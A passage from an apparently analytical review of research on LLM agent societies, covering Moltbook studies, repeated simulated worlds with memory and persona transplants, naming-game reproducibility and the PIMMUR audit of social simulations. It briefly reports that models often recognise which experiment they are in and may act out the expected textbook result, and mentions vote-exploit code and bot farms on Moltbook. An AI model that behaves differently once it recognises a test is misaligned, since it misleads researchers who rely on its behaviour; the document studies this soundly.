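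The way agents find posts may explain part of the gap. In Ning Li's data, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents happened through new posts with few votes. If an agent comments on the newest posts, and thousands of others are posting, it will rarely meet the same agent twice. Much of the contact on Moltbook was therefore one-off, so agents had little chance to use their memory of earlier partners.

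Some overall patterns resembled those of human communities. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers about 185,000 active agents and finds that a few accounts produce much of the activity and that attention to posts fades much as it does among people. But a newest-first feed and a few very active accounts could produce these patterns without any agent learning from another.

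### Did the agents influence one another?

Li and colleagues tested influence more directly. When an agent commented on a post, they compared about 20 of the agent's own posts from before the comment with about 20 from afterwards:

$$\Delta=\bar S_{\text{after}}-\bar S_{\text{before}}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average similarity in meaning between the agent's posts and the post it commented on. A positive $\Delta$ means the agent's posts became more similar to that post. The values of $\Delta$ centred on zero and looked much the same when the researchers substituted random posts from the same day.

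This test could miss a modest influence. An agent may comment on many other posts while it writes 20 of its own, and those posts could pull its writing in different directions. Agents may also choose to comment on posts that match what they are already writing about, which raises the "before" figure. Because the test needs so many posts before and after, it mainly covers very active agents, whereas the average agent in *MoltNet* posted seven times.

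Votes had no visible effect on what agents posted either. Li and colleagues divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch moved towards the best-scoring posts and away from the worst. Any such movement was no greater than when they shuffled the scores.

To look for leaders, researchers ranked the agents each day by PageRank, which gives more weight to attention from agents that receive a lot of attention themselves. A handful of agents stood out each day, but the group kept changing. Twelve days is a short time for leaders to establish themselves, though, especially on a site that grew from 19 active agents on the first day to more than 23,000 a week later.

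Feng and colleagues seem to contradict the result about votes, because they conclude that agents respond strongly to social reward. They found each agent's highest-scoring post and calculated

$$r=\frac{\text{posts after the highest-scoring post}}{\text{all of the agent's posts}}$$

They read an $r$ above 0.5 as a sign that success had made the agent more active, and report the strongest effect among agents with the most votes overall. But an agent that posts ten times at a steady pace, and gets the most votes on its third post, has an $r$ of 0.7 even if votes have no effect on how often it posts. This would happen often if early posts attracted more votes. Agents that keep posting also have more chances to collect votes, which could explain why the effect was strongest among the most popular agents. Adding votes to randomly chosen posts would show whether votes make agents post more.

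Even if Feng and colleagues are right, the two results are compatible, because an agent could post more after a success without changing what it writes about. Feng and colleagues report that agents' posts matched their profile descriptions less well after a success. But the match was already declining over time, and an agent's posts can move away from its profile without moving towards whatever won votes.

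Votes are also a poor measure of approval on Moltbook. The top post in Zhang and colleagues' data had a score of 730,718, about 27 times the number of agents in the sample. Another post contained working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. Three of the four highest-scoring posts came from accounts that Ning Li identifies as part of a bot farm, a group of accounts that someone controlled with a script. Fake votes weaken both studies' conclusions about reward.

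Feng and colleagues' evidence of shared conventions is more interesting. In 130 of 189 larger submolts, a language model classified some posts as following a clear local pattern. On 9 February, automated posts for creating a crypto token made up 96 per cent of everything on the site. Agents complained about these posts, including in submolts that the posts had not reached.

The complaints show agents reacting to what others did, though a single-session model might also complain if shown a feed full of spam. Agents need not have learned the local patterns from their communities, because 85.6 per cent of them took part in only one submolt and may have chosen one that suited them. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which uses 100 days of data, favours this kind of explanation for language differences between communities.

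### Which posts were the agents' own?

All these studies treat an account's posts as an agent's behaviour, but a person may have told the agent what to write. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that public traces alone can't show how far the agents acted on their own decisions. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people had registered the site's 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent, so people could also bypass the agents altogether.

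Ning Li tried to separate the two kinds of posting by their timing. A timer wakes an OpenClaw agent at regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment, so Li expected self-directed agents to post more regularly. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length:

$$\text{CoV}=\frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation of 0 for the time between its posts. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, and 29.9 per cent fell in between. The remaining agents, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

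These shares depend on which data are used. In Li's version from five days earlier, which covered a shorter period and required only three posts, 26.5 per cent of agents were autonomous and 36.8 per cent were human-influenced.

The method also assumes that an agent that wakes regularly will post regularly. Suppose that an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The gaps between its posts then have

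$$\text{CoV}=\sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups has a CoV of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody prompted it. It counts as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups. The 15.3 per cent classed as autonomous may therefore leave out many agents that ran on their own.

Interruptions can push such an agent into the human-influenced group. If its owner's laptop is on only during the day and the agent posts at 9, 11, 13, 15 and 17 o'clock, the long gap each night gives it a CoV of 1.17. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, and took this as a sign that people were operating most of the agents interactively. But laptops that are off at night would produce the same pattern.

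The method can also class human-directed accounts as autonomous. This would happen if a person wrote a script that posts advertisements every hour, or put a topic in the persona file and let the timer trigger the posts.

Li's main check on the method uses an outage. After the security breach on 31 January, the site went offline and reset every agent's access key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first.

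This evidence has several problems. Elsewhere in the same paper, Li states that the timer-driven agents resumed first. The overall figure of 36.9 per cent is close to the total in the earlier version of the paper, but the total in the newer version is 54.8 per cent. Li describes a 44-hour outage but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart. Li and colleagues also counted 19,753 active agents on 2 February, when the site should have been offline. The outage itself could have made regular posting look irregular, since an agent that posts every four hours, apart from one 48-hour gap, has a CoV of about 1.4 after 31 posts.

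Two other checks no longer support the method. In the earlier version, accounts with irregular timing had more promotional content and more often belonged to Twitter users without followers. With the larger dataset, neither link was statistically detectable. Li argues that timing, content and ownership capture different kinds of human involvement. That may be true, but then none of them can be used to confirm the others.

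### Who started the viral stories?

Li also traced each of six viral themes to the first post containing matching keywords. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the middle group. The first posts about "my human" and the secret language came from accounts that had posted too little to classify. Agents' talk of "my human" also matched a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions. Li concludes that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent and that the stories were overwhelmingly human-driven.

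The timing evidence for this is weak. Only 15.3 per cent of the classified agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time ($0.847^4\approx0.51$). The chance is somewhat lower if the draw favours frequent posters, since the autonomous agents posted more often. The first post to contain a keyword such as "awareness" also may not have started a trend.

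Li points out that the themes became less common after the outage, as expected if they had needed human effort. Anti-human posts fell most, from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts. But the second-largest fall was in "my human", a theme Li attributes to the site's instructions.

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, found that several of the most viral Moltbook screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. People were therefore behind some of the best-known stories, but the share of ordinary posts that agents produced without prompting is unknown.

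### Thirteen agents with known instructions

Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by running their own agents on Moltbook for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*. They deployed thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week, with about 400 scheduled sessions each. One had the standard settings and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the others, four differed from it in persona file, four in model, and four in operating rules and memory.

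The persona file had the largest effect on how much the agents wrote. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words across persona files, from 96 to 216 across the four other models, and from 66 to 93 across the rules and memory settings. The Contrarian persona produced the most questions and the most phrases of disagreement.

Wilson and colleagues call the persona file the "dominant behavioral lever" in their summary, but they conclude from their detailed comparison that no single layer dominates every kind of behaviour. The result is also less surprising given that the agent that averaged 9 words was told to speak rarely, and the message that woke each persona agent reminded it to follow its persona file. The experiment shows that agents follow strong instructions about style on a busy public site. The model might have mattered more if they had chosen four similar personas.

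A test of memory and autonomy used four agents. Two could post freely, and two had to check each action for accuracy and safety first. In each pair, one agent kept its memory files and the other lost them after every session. The table shows how many submolts each agent took part in.

| | Kept its memory files | Lost its memory files |
|---|---|---|
| Posted freely | 8 | 5 |
| Checked each action first | 4 | 11 |

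When agents posted freely, the one with memory used a wider range of submolts than the one without, but when agents checked first, the one with memory used a narrower range. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent with 11 submolts, which had no memory, explored more because it could not form habits. That wouldn't explain why the other agent without memory explored less than its counterpart. With only one agent per condition, chance could account for the whole pattern, and ruling this out would require several copies of each agent.

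The no-memory condition may not have removed all memory either. Wilson and colleagues report that each agent's conversation continued across wake-ups, so an agent whose files were gone may still have had earlier text in its input.

### Was a shared memory missing?

Li and colleagues attribute the lack of stable structure on Moltbook to "the absence of shared social memory". To test whether the agents recognised the same leading figures, the researchers published 45 posts asking them to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments. Five of those drew comments that named a user or post, and one drew valid references, which were inconsistent with one another.

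So the agents that answered had no common list of important members. But agents may have ignored the other 30 questions for unrelated reasons. In *MoltNet*'s data, 65.6 per cent of all posts received no comments, almost the same share as for the test questions. In Li and colleagues' own earlier sample, however, only 19 per cent of posts received none.

Nobody has tested whether a shared memory would have changed the outcome. Li and colleagues observed one forum and did not vary what the agents could remember. Studies based on public data can't easily test the effect of memory, because the memory files stay on the owners' machines. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that these files are optional and typically don't contain everything an agent has read on the site. Wilson and colleagues did vary private memory, but they measured writing style and the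 choice of submolts, and their four agents were too few to show whether a community forms leaders.

Another possible explanation is that many agents left quickly. Of the 629 that Ning Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing in the following days. Others may have kept missing one another in the feed. Agents in the naming game reached simple agreement using only private records, so a shared memory isn't required for that. But the game rewarded them for matching, and agents on Moltbook had no such reason to agree.

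Researchers could test Li and colleagues' explanation directly by running several copies of a small forum with the same agents. In some copies, every agent's prompt would include a regularly updated list of well-known members and past decisions, while in the others it would include neutral text of the same length. If lasting leaders appeared only in the forums with the list, that would support the explanation.

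### Moltbook after its first months

Moltbook was still running in late 2026. Meta bought it in March, and in June the site listed about 2.9 million registered agents, roughly 207,000 of them as human-verified. Since February, accounts have had to solve a garbled maths problem before their posts appear. This is meant to keep humans out, but a person can have a language model solve it.

Most of the studies cover only the site's first days or weeks, when it was growing rapidly and attracting crypto promoters, so they may be a poor guide to how its agents behave now. *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Meta hopes to build a larger network, in which billions of its Muse agents would work together for people and businesses. If Meta runs those agents itself, it could record which actions followed a user's request. Researchers studying Moltbook's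 public posts did not have that information.

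## Do the same patterns return when the same world is run again?

Nobody can restart Moltbook to see whether its agents would found a lobster religion again, but researchers can run a small simulated world repeatedly. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of fifty agents ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total.

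All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open model whose weights the researchers could keep fixed. Each had a persona text that never changed, taken from a public collection of invented Americans, and a memory that started empty and that the agent wrote itself. The agents could meet only on three platforms:

- *Plaza*, a public feed like Twitter, where agents could post, comment, like and follow.
- *Wire*, for private messages.
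- *Parlor*, for group workspaces like those on Slack.

Nobody gave the agents a task, a role or a list of friends. The harness woke an agent when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity, and the agent could then read, reply, post, write to its memory or stop.

The ten worlds began with the same personas and schedules, and with empty memories. They could diverge because the software samples each reply at random, and one different reply changes what other agents see and when they act.

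At eleven points in each world, the researchers saved every agent's persona, memory and conversation history. They used these files to create copies of the agents outside the world and gave the copies personality questionnaires and other tasks. The agents still in the world never saw the questions, so the testing couldn't affect what happened next.

### From a crowd to a few pairs

In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first and then narrowed down to a few. Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if either one messaged, mentioned or read the other. From one hour to the next, 57 per cent of the pairs in recent contact lost contact, and a pair out of contact had a 1.4 per cent chance of resuming. A pair that stayed in contact for seven hours in a row counted as a "sustained dyad". Each world had an average of about 81 sustained dyads out of 1,225 possible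 pairs.

A pair that had lasted seven hours had an 81 per cent chance of still being in contact an hour later. If that chance stayed constant, such pairs would last only about five hours more on average. Reading counts as contact, so some pairs may have consisted mainly of one agent following the other's posts.

The researchers also compared 37 measures across the ten worlds, such as how clustered the network was and how often talking pairs became lasting ones. They called a measure stable if its standard deviation across worlds was less than 0.71 times its average, and 32 passed. This is a lenient test, since a measure that averaged 10 could typically vary between 3 and 17 and still pass. Most varied much less than that. Among the 31 stable measures that the researchers plotted, the median ratio of standard deviation to average was 0.17 and the highest was 0.46. But the 32 results aren't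 all independent evidence, because some of the measures overlap. For example, two measures of clustering had a correlation of 0.98.

The five measures that failed concerned whether agents preferred others like themselves, for example from the same region. Their averages were close to zero, which makes it very hard to pass a test that divides by the average, so these failures don't mean the worlds differed greatly.

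### Did the same agents pair up again?

Contact between agents could narrow to a few pairs in every run, but different pairs each time. To find out whether particular pairs recurred, Alisch and colleagues had to account for sociable agents, which often end up together just because they have many partners.

Suppose four agents, Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, each have exactly one lasting partner in every world. There are three ways to pair them up, so by chance Ana would be with Ben in one world out of three. If Ana and Ben were together in eight worlds out of ten, chance would be a poor explanation, because random pairing would put them together in eight or more of the ten only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

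Now suppose that Ana pairs with everyone and the others pair only with Ana. Ana and Ben are together in all ten worlds, but this shows only that Ana is sociable, because no other arrangement would keep each agent's number of partners unchanged. A cruder model that gave every pair the same chance would make the recurrence look surprising.

Fifty agents have too many possible arrangements to list, so the researchers shuffled the pairs by computer. They took two lasting pairs from the same world, such as Ana–Ben and Cal–Dee, and swapped partners to get Ana–Dee and Cal–Ben. Repeating this many times scrambles who is paired with whom but leaves each agent's number of partners unchanged. They made 400 shuffled versions and counted how many pairs recurred by chance.

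| Worlds in which the pair lasted | Pairs observed | Expected if every pair is equally likely | Expected with each agent's sociability fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 544 | 604.8 | 549.1 |
| 2 or more | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 or more | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 or more | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 or more | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The cruder model would have greatly overstated the recurrence. With sociability fixed, 1.9 times as many pairs as expected lasted in four or more worlds, and 2.7 times as many in five or more. None of the 400 shuffled versions had 23 or more pairs that lasted in at least four worlds. The excess also appeared when the researchers used any cutoff from five to ten hours to define a lasting pair, but not when they used four.

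However, the excess is about 11 pairs. Of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world, 370 lasted in only one. A map of the friendships from a single run would mostly show ones that arose by chance, although its overall shape would be much the same in another run.

Alisch and colleagues suggest that some agents tend to choose each other because of stable features of the agents themselves. The shared schedule may also have contributed. If two agents took their first turns close together, they might have seen each other's opening posts in every world, and the shuffling doesn't correct for this. Varying the schedule between worlds would show whether it mattered.

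### What happened at first contact

Similarity in personality barely predicted which agents would pair up. Agents with similar persona texts were only slightly more likely to form a lasting pair, and differences in questionnaire answers had no detectable effect.

The agents' messages to one another were more informative. The researchers passed each message through two other language models and, as with the Assistant Axis, measured how far each model's internal activity lay along certain directions. They used directions for 11 emotions in the first model and 241 traits in the second. They then looked at the first two hours in which a pair was in contact. Based on the emotion measurements, pairs in which both agents differed strongly from the group's average in a similar direction became lasting pairs at 1.24 times the usual hourly rate. Based on the trait measurements, they did so at 1.30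 times the usual rate. For pairs whose expression pointed in different directions, the rate was as low as 0.69 times the usual rate for emotions and 0.59 times for traits.

These results don't show that emotional rapport held the pairs together. The researchers trained statistical models on nine worlds and measured how often each model ranked a pair that lasted above one that didn't in the tenth. Guessing would score 0.5. A model that used expression at first contact scored 0.65, while one that used how much the two agents talked, whether both replied and how active they had been before scored 0.75. Adding expression to the information about their talk improved the score by only 0.001. Two agents that exchange many messages may also pick up each other's tone, so the similarity could result from the early conversation.

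### Swapping memories and personas

For the transplants, Alisch and colleagues ran a separate world with an additional agent that had a strongly authoritarian persona. They gave this agent's memory to copies of twenty ordinary agents, leaving their personas unchanged. They also gave the memories of ordinary agents to the authoritarian persona. Each combination completed 40 tasks, from which the researchers calculated 105 measures of behaviour. On their scale, 0 is the centre of the ordinary agents' results and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

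| Persona | Memory | Average distance from ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.898 |

By these averages, memory alone covered 59 per cent of the distance between the two kinds of agent, and persona alone 53 per cent. Alisch and colleagues summarise both as about 60 per cent. Memory had the larger effect for 15 of the 20 recipients, but the difference was small.

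This is good evidence that the contents of a memory store can change an agent's behaviour even when its model and persona stay the same. It's less clear that the experiences recorded there caused the change. The authoritarian agent wrote its own notes, so they probably expressed its views as well as recording events. Copying them may have given the recipient something close to a second persona file. Giving the recipient a neutral account of the same events would test whether the events alone change its behaviour.

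The donor was also extreme, about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary agents, and all twenty pairs used it. A memory from a more typical agent might have much less effect. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that other donors' personas might outweigh their memories, or the reverse.

The scale measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is, so an agent could score 0.6 without resembling the authoritarian one. However, the altered agents fall between the two originals on the researchers' map of the two main dimensions of the results, which supports the claim that they moved towards the donor.

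### Restarting an agent with another's past

Alisch and colleagues also tested whether a transplant changes what an agent does inside a running world. They restarted the authoritarian agent's world from the point where it had ended, and swapped that agent's memories and conversation history with those of an ordinary agent. By then the authoritarian agent had stopped posting or reading anything. After the swap, the ordinary agent also did nothing on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unchanged copy of it took 49 actions. In all 45 of its turns, its private reasoning resembled the authoritarian agent's more than the unchanged copy's. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's past, became active again but took only four actions.

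A swap between two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, is more informative. In an unchanged restart, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages to other agents in a day, all to its usual partner. When given Leonard's past, it sent 1,148, of which 37 per cent went to Leonard's former lasting partners and 10 per cent to Jacquelynn's. Mary, one of Leonard's partners, sent his account 574 messages in the unchanged restart. After the swap, she sent none to his account and 30 to Jacquelynn's.

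Mary's memory was unchanged, so part of the relationship moved with Leonard's past to another account. Part of it stayed with Leonard's original account, which still followed Mary on the plaza. The agent now using that account sent 272 messages in response to her posts.

The researchers also exchanged Leonard's and Jacquelynn's personas but kept their pasts the same. This changed how active the accounts were about as much as exchanging their pasts did. That fits Wilson and colleagues' finding on Moltbook that the persona file strongly affects how much an agent writes. But exchanging personas hardly changed whether the accounts used private messages or public posts, and it did not make either account's private reasoning more like the other's.

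These restarts moved the conversation history along with the memory store, so the effect of the notes can't be separated from the effect of the history. A model given a long transcript in which it repeatedly chose to do nothing may well continue the pattern without reading any notes. Each swap also ran only once, for about a day, so the exact message counts could be quite different in another run.

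### Other personas and other models

The recurring pairs have appeared only in the configuration with the original personas and Qwen3.5. Alisch and colleagues ran five worlds with each of three other sets of personas, and no set showed more recurrence than the chance model predicted. Five worlds are too few to detect an effect of this size. When the researchers picked five of their original ten worlds at random, they usually couldn't detect the effect either. But those samples still tended to show more recurring pairs than expected, while the other sets of personas showed fewer, which is some evidence against the effect in those sets.

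The test with Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, was stronger because it used ten worlds. Eleven pairs lasted in three or more worlds, compared with 21.4 expected by chance, and none lasted in four or more. If the effect had been as strong as with Qwen3.5, about 3.7 pairs would be expected to last in four or more worlds, and the probability of seeing none would have been about 2 per cent.

The results for Llama 4 Scout also show that one run can mislead. In its first world, pairs with strong and similar emotions at first contact became lasting pairs at 1.39 times the usual rate, a larger effect than with Qwen3.5. Over ten worlds, the average was 1.04, indistinguishable from no effect. With Qwen3.5, the effect was present over ten worlds, and the effect for emotions also appeared with two of the other three sets of personas.

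Even the narrowing to a few partners depends on the model. Qwen3.5 agents had an average of 3.2 lasting partners, and Llama 4 Scout agents had 2.6. In single worlds, GLM-4.5-Air agents had 23, and agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest model tested, had 39 of a possible 49. When almost every agent is paired with almost every other, the same pairs will necessarily recur, so there is little choice of partner to compare between runs.

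Other teams can't simply rerun the worlds to check these results, because the software that ran them is proprietary. Alisch and colleagues do offer their analysis scripts and data on request.

### Other simulations run more than once

In other simulations, too, some outcomes recur across runs while the details vary. Flint Ashery and colleagues ran a ten-letter naming game 20 to 40 times with each model. The groups kept reaching agreement, but not always on the same letter.

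Recurrence doesn't show where a pattern comes from. Barrie and Törnberg have objected that the models may be reproducing descriptions of the naming game from their training data. More runs can't settle this, because a model that recognises the game would do so every time. Flint Ashery and colleagues point out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that groups favoured certain letters even when single agents had no initial preference. Knowledge of the game would explain why a group agrees, but it is harder to see how it would explain a preference for a particular letter.

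A result can also be highly repeatable and still depend on the prompt's wording. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt the two-letter naming game with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ran each of eight versions 20 times. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's next choice as an outside observer. With that wording, groups settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs. When the prompt addressed the model as a player, they settled on M in all 20 and agreed about three times as fast.

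Six other changes, such as presenting the memories as a story instead of a table, made no detectable difference, but 20 runs are too few to detect small effects. Seven wins in 20 runs are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 18 to 57 per cent, which is too wide a range to tell which letter the groups preferred.

Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations and found that none fully specified how it called its main language model. A team that rebuilds one of these simulations from the published description could therefore get a different result without making a mistake.

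Even exact reruns can differ enough to change a conclusion. *MANGO Arena* (2026) describes a simulated supply chain in which language models order stock, and small swings in customer demand can become large swings in orders. When games were rerun with identical prompts, settings and random seeds, the factory's measure of these swings rose from 6.9 to 113.4 in one game with a model called Luna. In the second round of games, a fire in the supply chain made the factory's swings about six times as large, but in the first round it made almost no difference. The first round's comparison is less reliable because some of its games without a fire included failed calls to the model. In both rounds, the models amplified changes in demand at every stage of the chain.

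### No world ran without memory

Alisch and colleagues varied the personas, models and platforms, but don't report a world in which the agents had no memory. Their ten runs show that the narrowing and some of the pairs are regular features of one configuration, but not that memory produced either.

Agents without notes might pair up too. On one of the platforms, a reply triggers a notification that wakes the other agent and gives it something to answer, so an exchange can continue without memory. The conversation history and the lists of whom an agent follows also record past contact. A no-memory world would therefore have to remove both the notes and the history, and a further version could clear the follow lists. If agents in those worlds formed lasting pairs just as often as agents with memory, the pairs would not be an emergent effect of memory in the sense defined earlier.

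In this study, only the transplants varied memory while holding the persona fixed. They compared one memory with another, so they show that a memory's contents affect how an agent behaves, but not that a group needs memory to form lasting pairs.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times with groups of 16 agents that could play only with their neighbours in a network. They used eight networks and let agents remember their last two, five or ten encounters, with 18 runs of each combination. In networks where any two agents were only a few steps apart, longer memory made groups take longer to settle. In networks with tight local clusters, it made them settle sooner, but often with several letters still in use. Researchers who used only one network could have missed this difference however often they repeated the experiment.

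Mehdizadeh and Hilbert deliberately left out groups with no memory. Hishiki and colleagues included such groups in their Prisoner's Dilemma and ran them ten times, but those agents played for fixed payoffs. Nobody has made the same comparison in a world like that of Alisch and colleagues, where agents have no goal and choose whom to interact with.

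## How should a newly reported pattern be tested?

Rerunning a world can show that a pattern recurs, but it may recur because of instructions in the prompt or because the model recognises the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reports that both problems were widespread in an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

### The audit and its six criteria

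The name PIMMUR comes from the initials of six criteria, which the researchers drew up after a pilot review of 39 papers.

| Criterion | What it requires | Simulations that met it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for example in background or personality | 85.4 |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another instead of to summary figures from the researcher | 92.6 |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5 |
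| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't steer agents towards the expected result | 46.7 |
| Unawareness | Models can't tell from the prompt what the experiment is about | 37.7 |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on people, and not only with a theory | 36.1 |

These percentages leave out simulations whose papers gave too little information, so the true figures are probably lower. Only 14 of the 576 simulations met all six criteria.

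To test unawareness, the researchers showed each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the simulation was studying. The models recognised the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases, compared with 50.8 per cent for older models in the pilot review. A model that recognises a classic experiment may act out the textbook result. The two sets of papers differ, but the increase suggests that this problem grows as models improve.

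The same six models classified 50.6 per cent of the prompts as constraining the outcome. This figure is less certain, because GPT-5.6 flagged 72 per cent of the prompts and Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged only 27 per cent. The models also tended to count a personality description as steering, which human experts did not.

The researchers then repeated five published experiments under stricter conditions. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they heard fake news. Without that instruction, the share of agents who ended up believing the news fell from 56.1 to 32.8 per cent. Messages in a Telephone game lost accuracy faster when the prompt didn't ask for it, and agents followed a majority less often when they had to infer its opinion from conversation. But in a simulation of a growing social network, a few agents still gathered far more connections than the rest. According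 to the paper's summary, such effects "often vanish or reverse". The detailed results are milder, since four effects weakened or changed and one held up.

### One reproduction in detail

One of the four was *social balance*. According to this theory from social psychology, groups of three tend towards arrangements without tension, such as three friends, or two friends with a common enemy. In the original simulation, three agents received a prompt describing who liked and disliked whom, and each had to say whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. The agents often named the theory in their reasoning.

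In the reproduction, the agents had distinct personalities and had to work out one another's relationships by talking. They described their feelings in their own words, and software classified each description as positive or negative. The researchers ran both versions on Llama 3 70B, ten times from each of the 64 possible starting arrangements. The groups were balanced in 60.7 per cent of cases in the original version and 34.4 per cent in the reproduction.

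Requiring conversation alone made almost no difference. The balanced share fell by 14 percentage points when the researchers added distinct personalities, and by 26 points when they added the measures that hid the theory. In the new version, an agent with two friends who disliked each other typically remarked on the conflict and stayed friends with both.

If balance requires mutual feelings in every pair, only five of the 64 starting arrangements (8 per cent) are balanced, so the groups still moved towards balance. All five reproductions used old models, and newer ones might respond differently to the stricter conditions.

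### Which criteria apply to the agents themselves?

The audit concerns claims about human society, and the researchers state that their principles don't apply to studies of how a group of machines itself behaves. Such a study can use identical agents, and it needs human data only if someone claims that the agents resemble people. The experimenter switches interaction and memory on and off as test conditions.

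Minimal control still matters, because behaviour that the prompt specified isn't emergent. Unawareness matters too, because if agents invent customs after guessing that a researcher hopes to see some, those customs may never appear among agents doing ordinary work. The audit's category closest to Smallville and the AI Village is open-ended agent societies. There, 87.5 per cent of simulations met the unawareness criterion but only 37.5 per cent met the minimal control criterion, although the category contains just ten simulations.

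### Defining a ritual before looking for it

Suppose 50 agents share a chat for two weeks, and someone reports that the agents have developed a ritual. Before going idle each evening, they post "lamps out" and one thing they learned that day. Researchers have made similar claims. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated agents around a bar that could become too crowded. Late in one run, hashtags such as "#collaboration" spread among the agents, and the researchers took this as a sign that collective norms were emerging.

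A test of the evening ritual needs a definition that a stranger could apply to a log. One possibility is to count a world as having a ritual if it meets two conditions:

- On a given evening, at least half of the agents active that day use the same closing phrase.
- The same phrase passes that test on at least five of the last seven evenings.

The definition does not include what the agents learned, because many harnesses prompt agents to write a daily note, which a model could easily turn into a public summary.

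Researchers should define the ritual before running any new worlds, because a long log contains many things that could pass for one. If they would accept any of 20 patterns, and each appears independently by chance in 5 per cent of worlds, about 64 per cent of worlds will contain at least one ($1-0.95^{20}$). They should also decide whether a different phrase would count, because groups might reliably agree on a phrase but choose a different one each time, as in the naming game. The world that prompted the report can't count as evidence for the ritual, since nobody would have proposed the test if the ritual hadn't appeared there.

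Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, add a useful step. They run the simulation without the factor they want to test and check that the outcome could increase or decrease. If agents never go idle in the evening, for example, no condition can produce a closing ritual. The researchers adjust such settings and freeze them before running the comparison, so they can't keep changing the simulation until it gives the result they hoped for.

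### Memory and contact, on and off

The main experiment crosses memory with contact. The model, personas, instructions, tasks and schedule stay the same in all four conditions.

| | Contact on | Contact off |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory on** | The reported set-up. Does the ritual recur? | Agents keep notes but work alone. Do they settle on the same phrase separately? |
| **Memory off** | Agents talk but start each day fresh. Can one day's conversation produce a shared phrase? | Fresh agents work alone. Do the model and the prompt produce the phrase by themselves? |

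If fresh agents working alone often end with "lamps out", the phrase comes from the model or its instructions, and the other conditions can show only whether memory or contact makes it more common. The researcher can score agents that work alone by pooling the logs of 50 of them as a group. If most of these agents adopt the same phrase only when they keep notes, memory is bringing out a shared tendency, and contact isn't necessary.

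Agents that talk but have no memory can hardly keep a phrase from one day to the next unless the model already favours it, so a researcher would learn little from finding no lasting ritual among them. Checking whether they agree on some phrase each evening is more informative. The researcher must also clear the previous day's chat, or the agents could copy the phrase from it.

Turning off contact between agents also removes much of what they do all day, so agents working alone need to write as much as those in contact. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) included this control in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They ran groups of eight copies of a Qwen3 model and gave each copy a private briefing on how to divide a budget. In some groups the copies then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, in others each copy wrote to itself for 30 rounds, and in the rest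 they did neither. Before and after, every copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets, and the researchers added up the changes in its five trait scores.

| After the briefing | Average change, community grants | Average change, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| 30 rounds of private writing | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| 30 rounds of conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

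Compared with the briefing alone, conversation raised the change by about 0.92 points in one task and 0.91 in the other. Private writing produced about three-quarters of that increase, and the rest was small enough in both tasks to be due to chance. This control suggests that most of the drift in copies of a model comes from writing at length, although Zheng and colleagues attribute it to social interaction.

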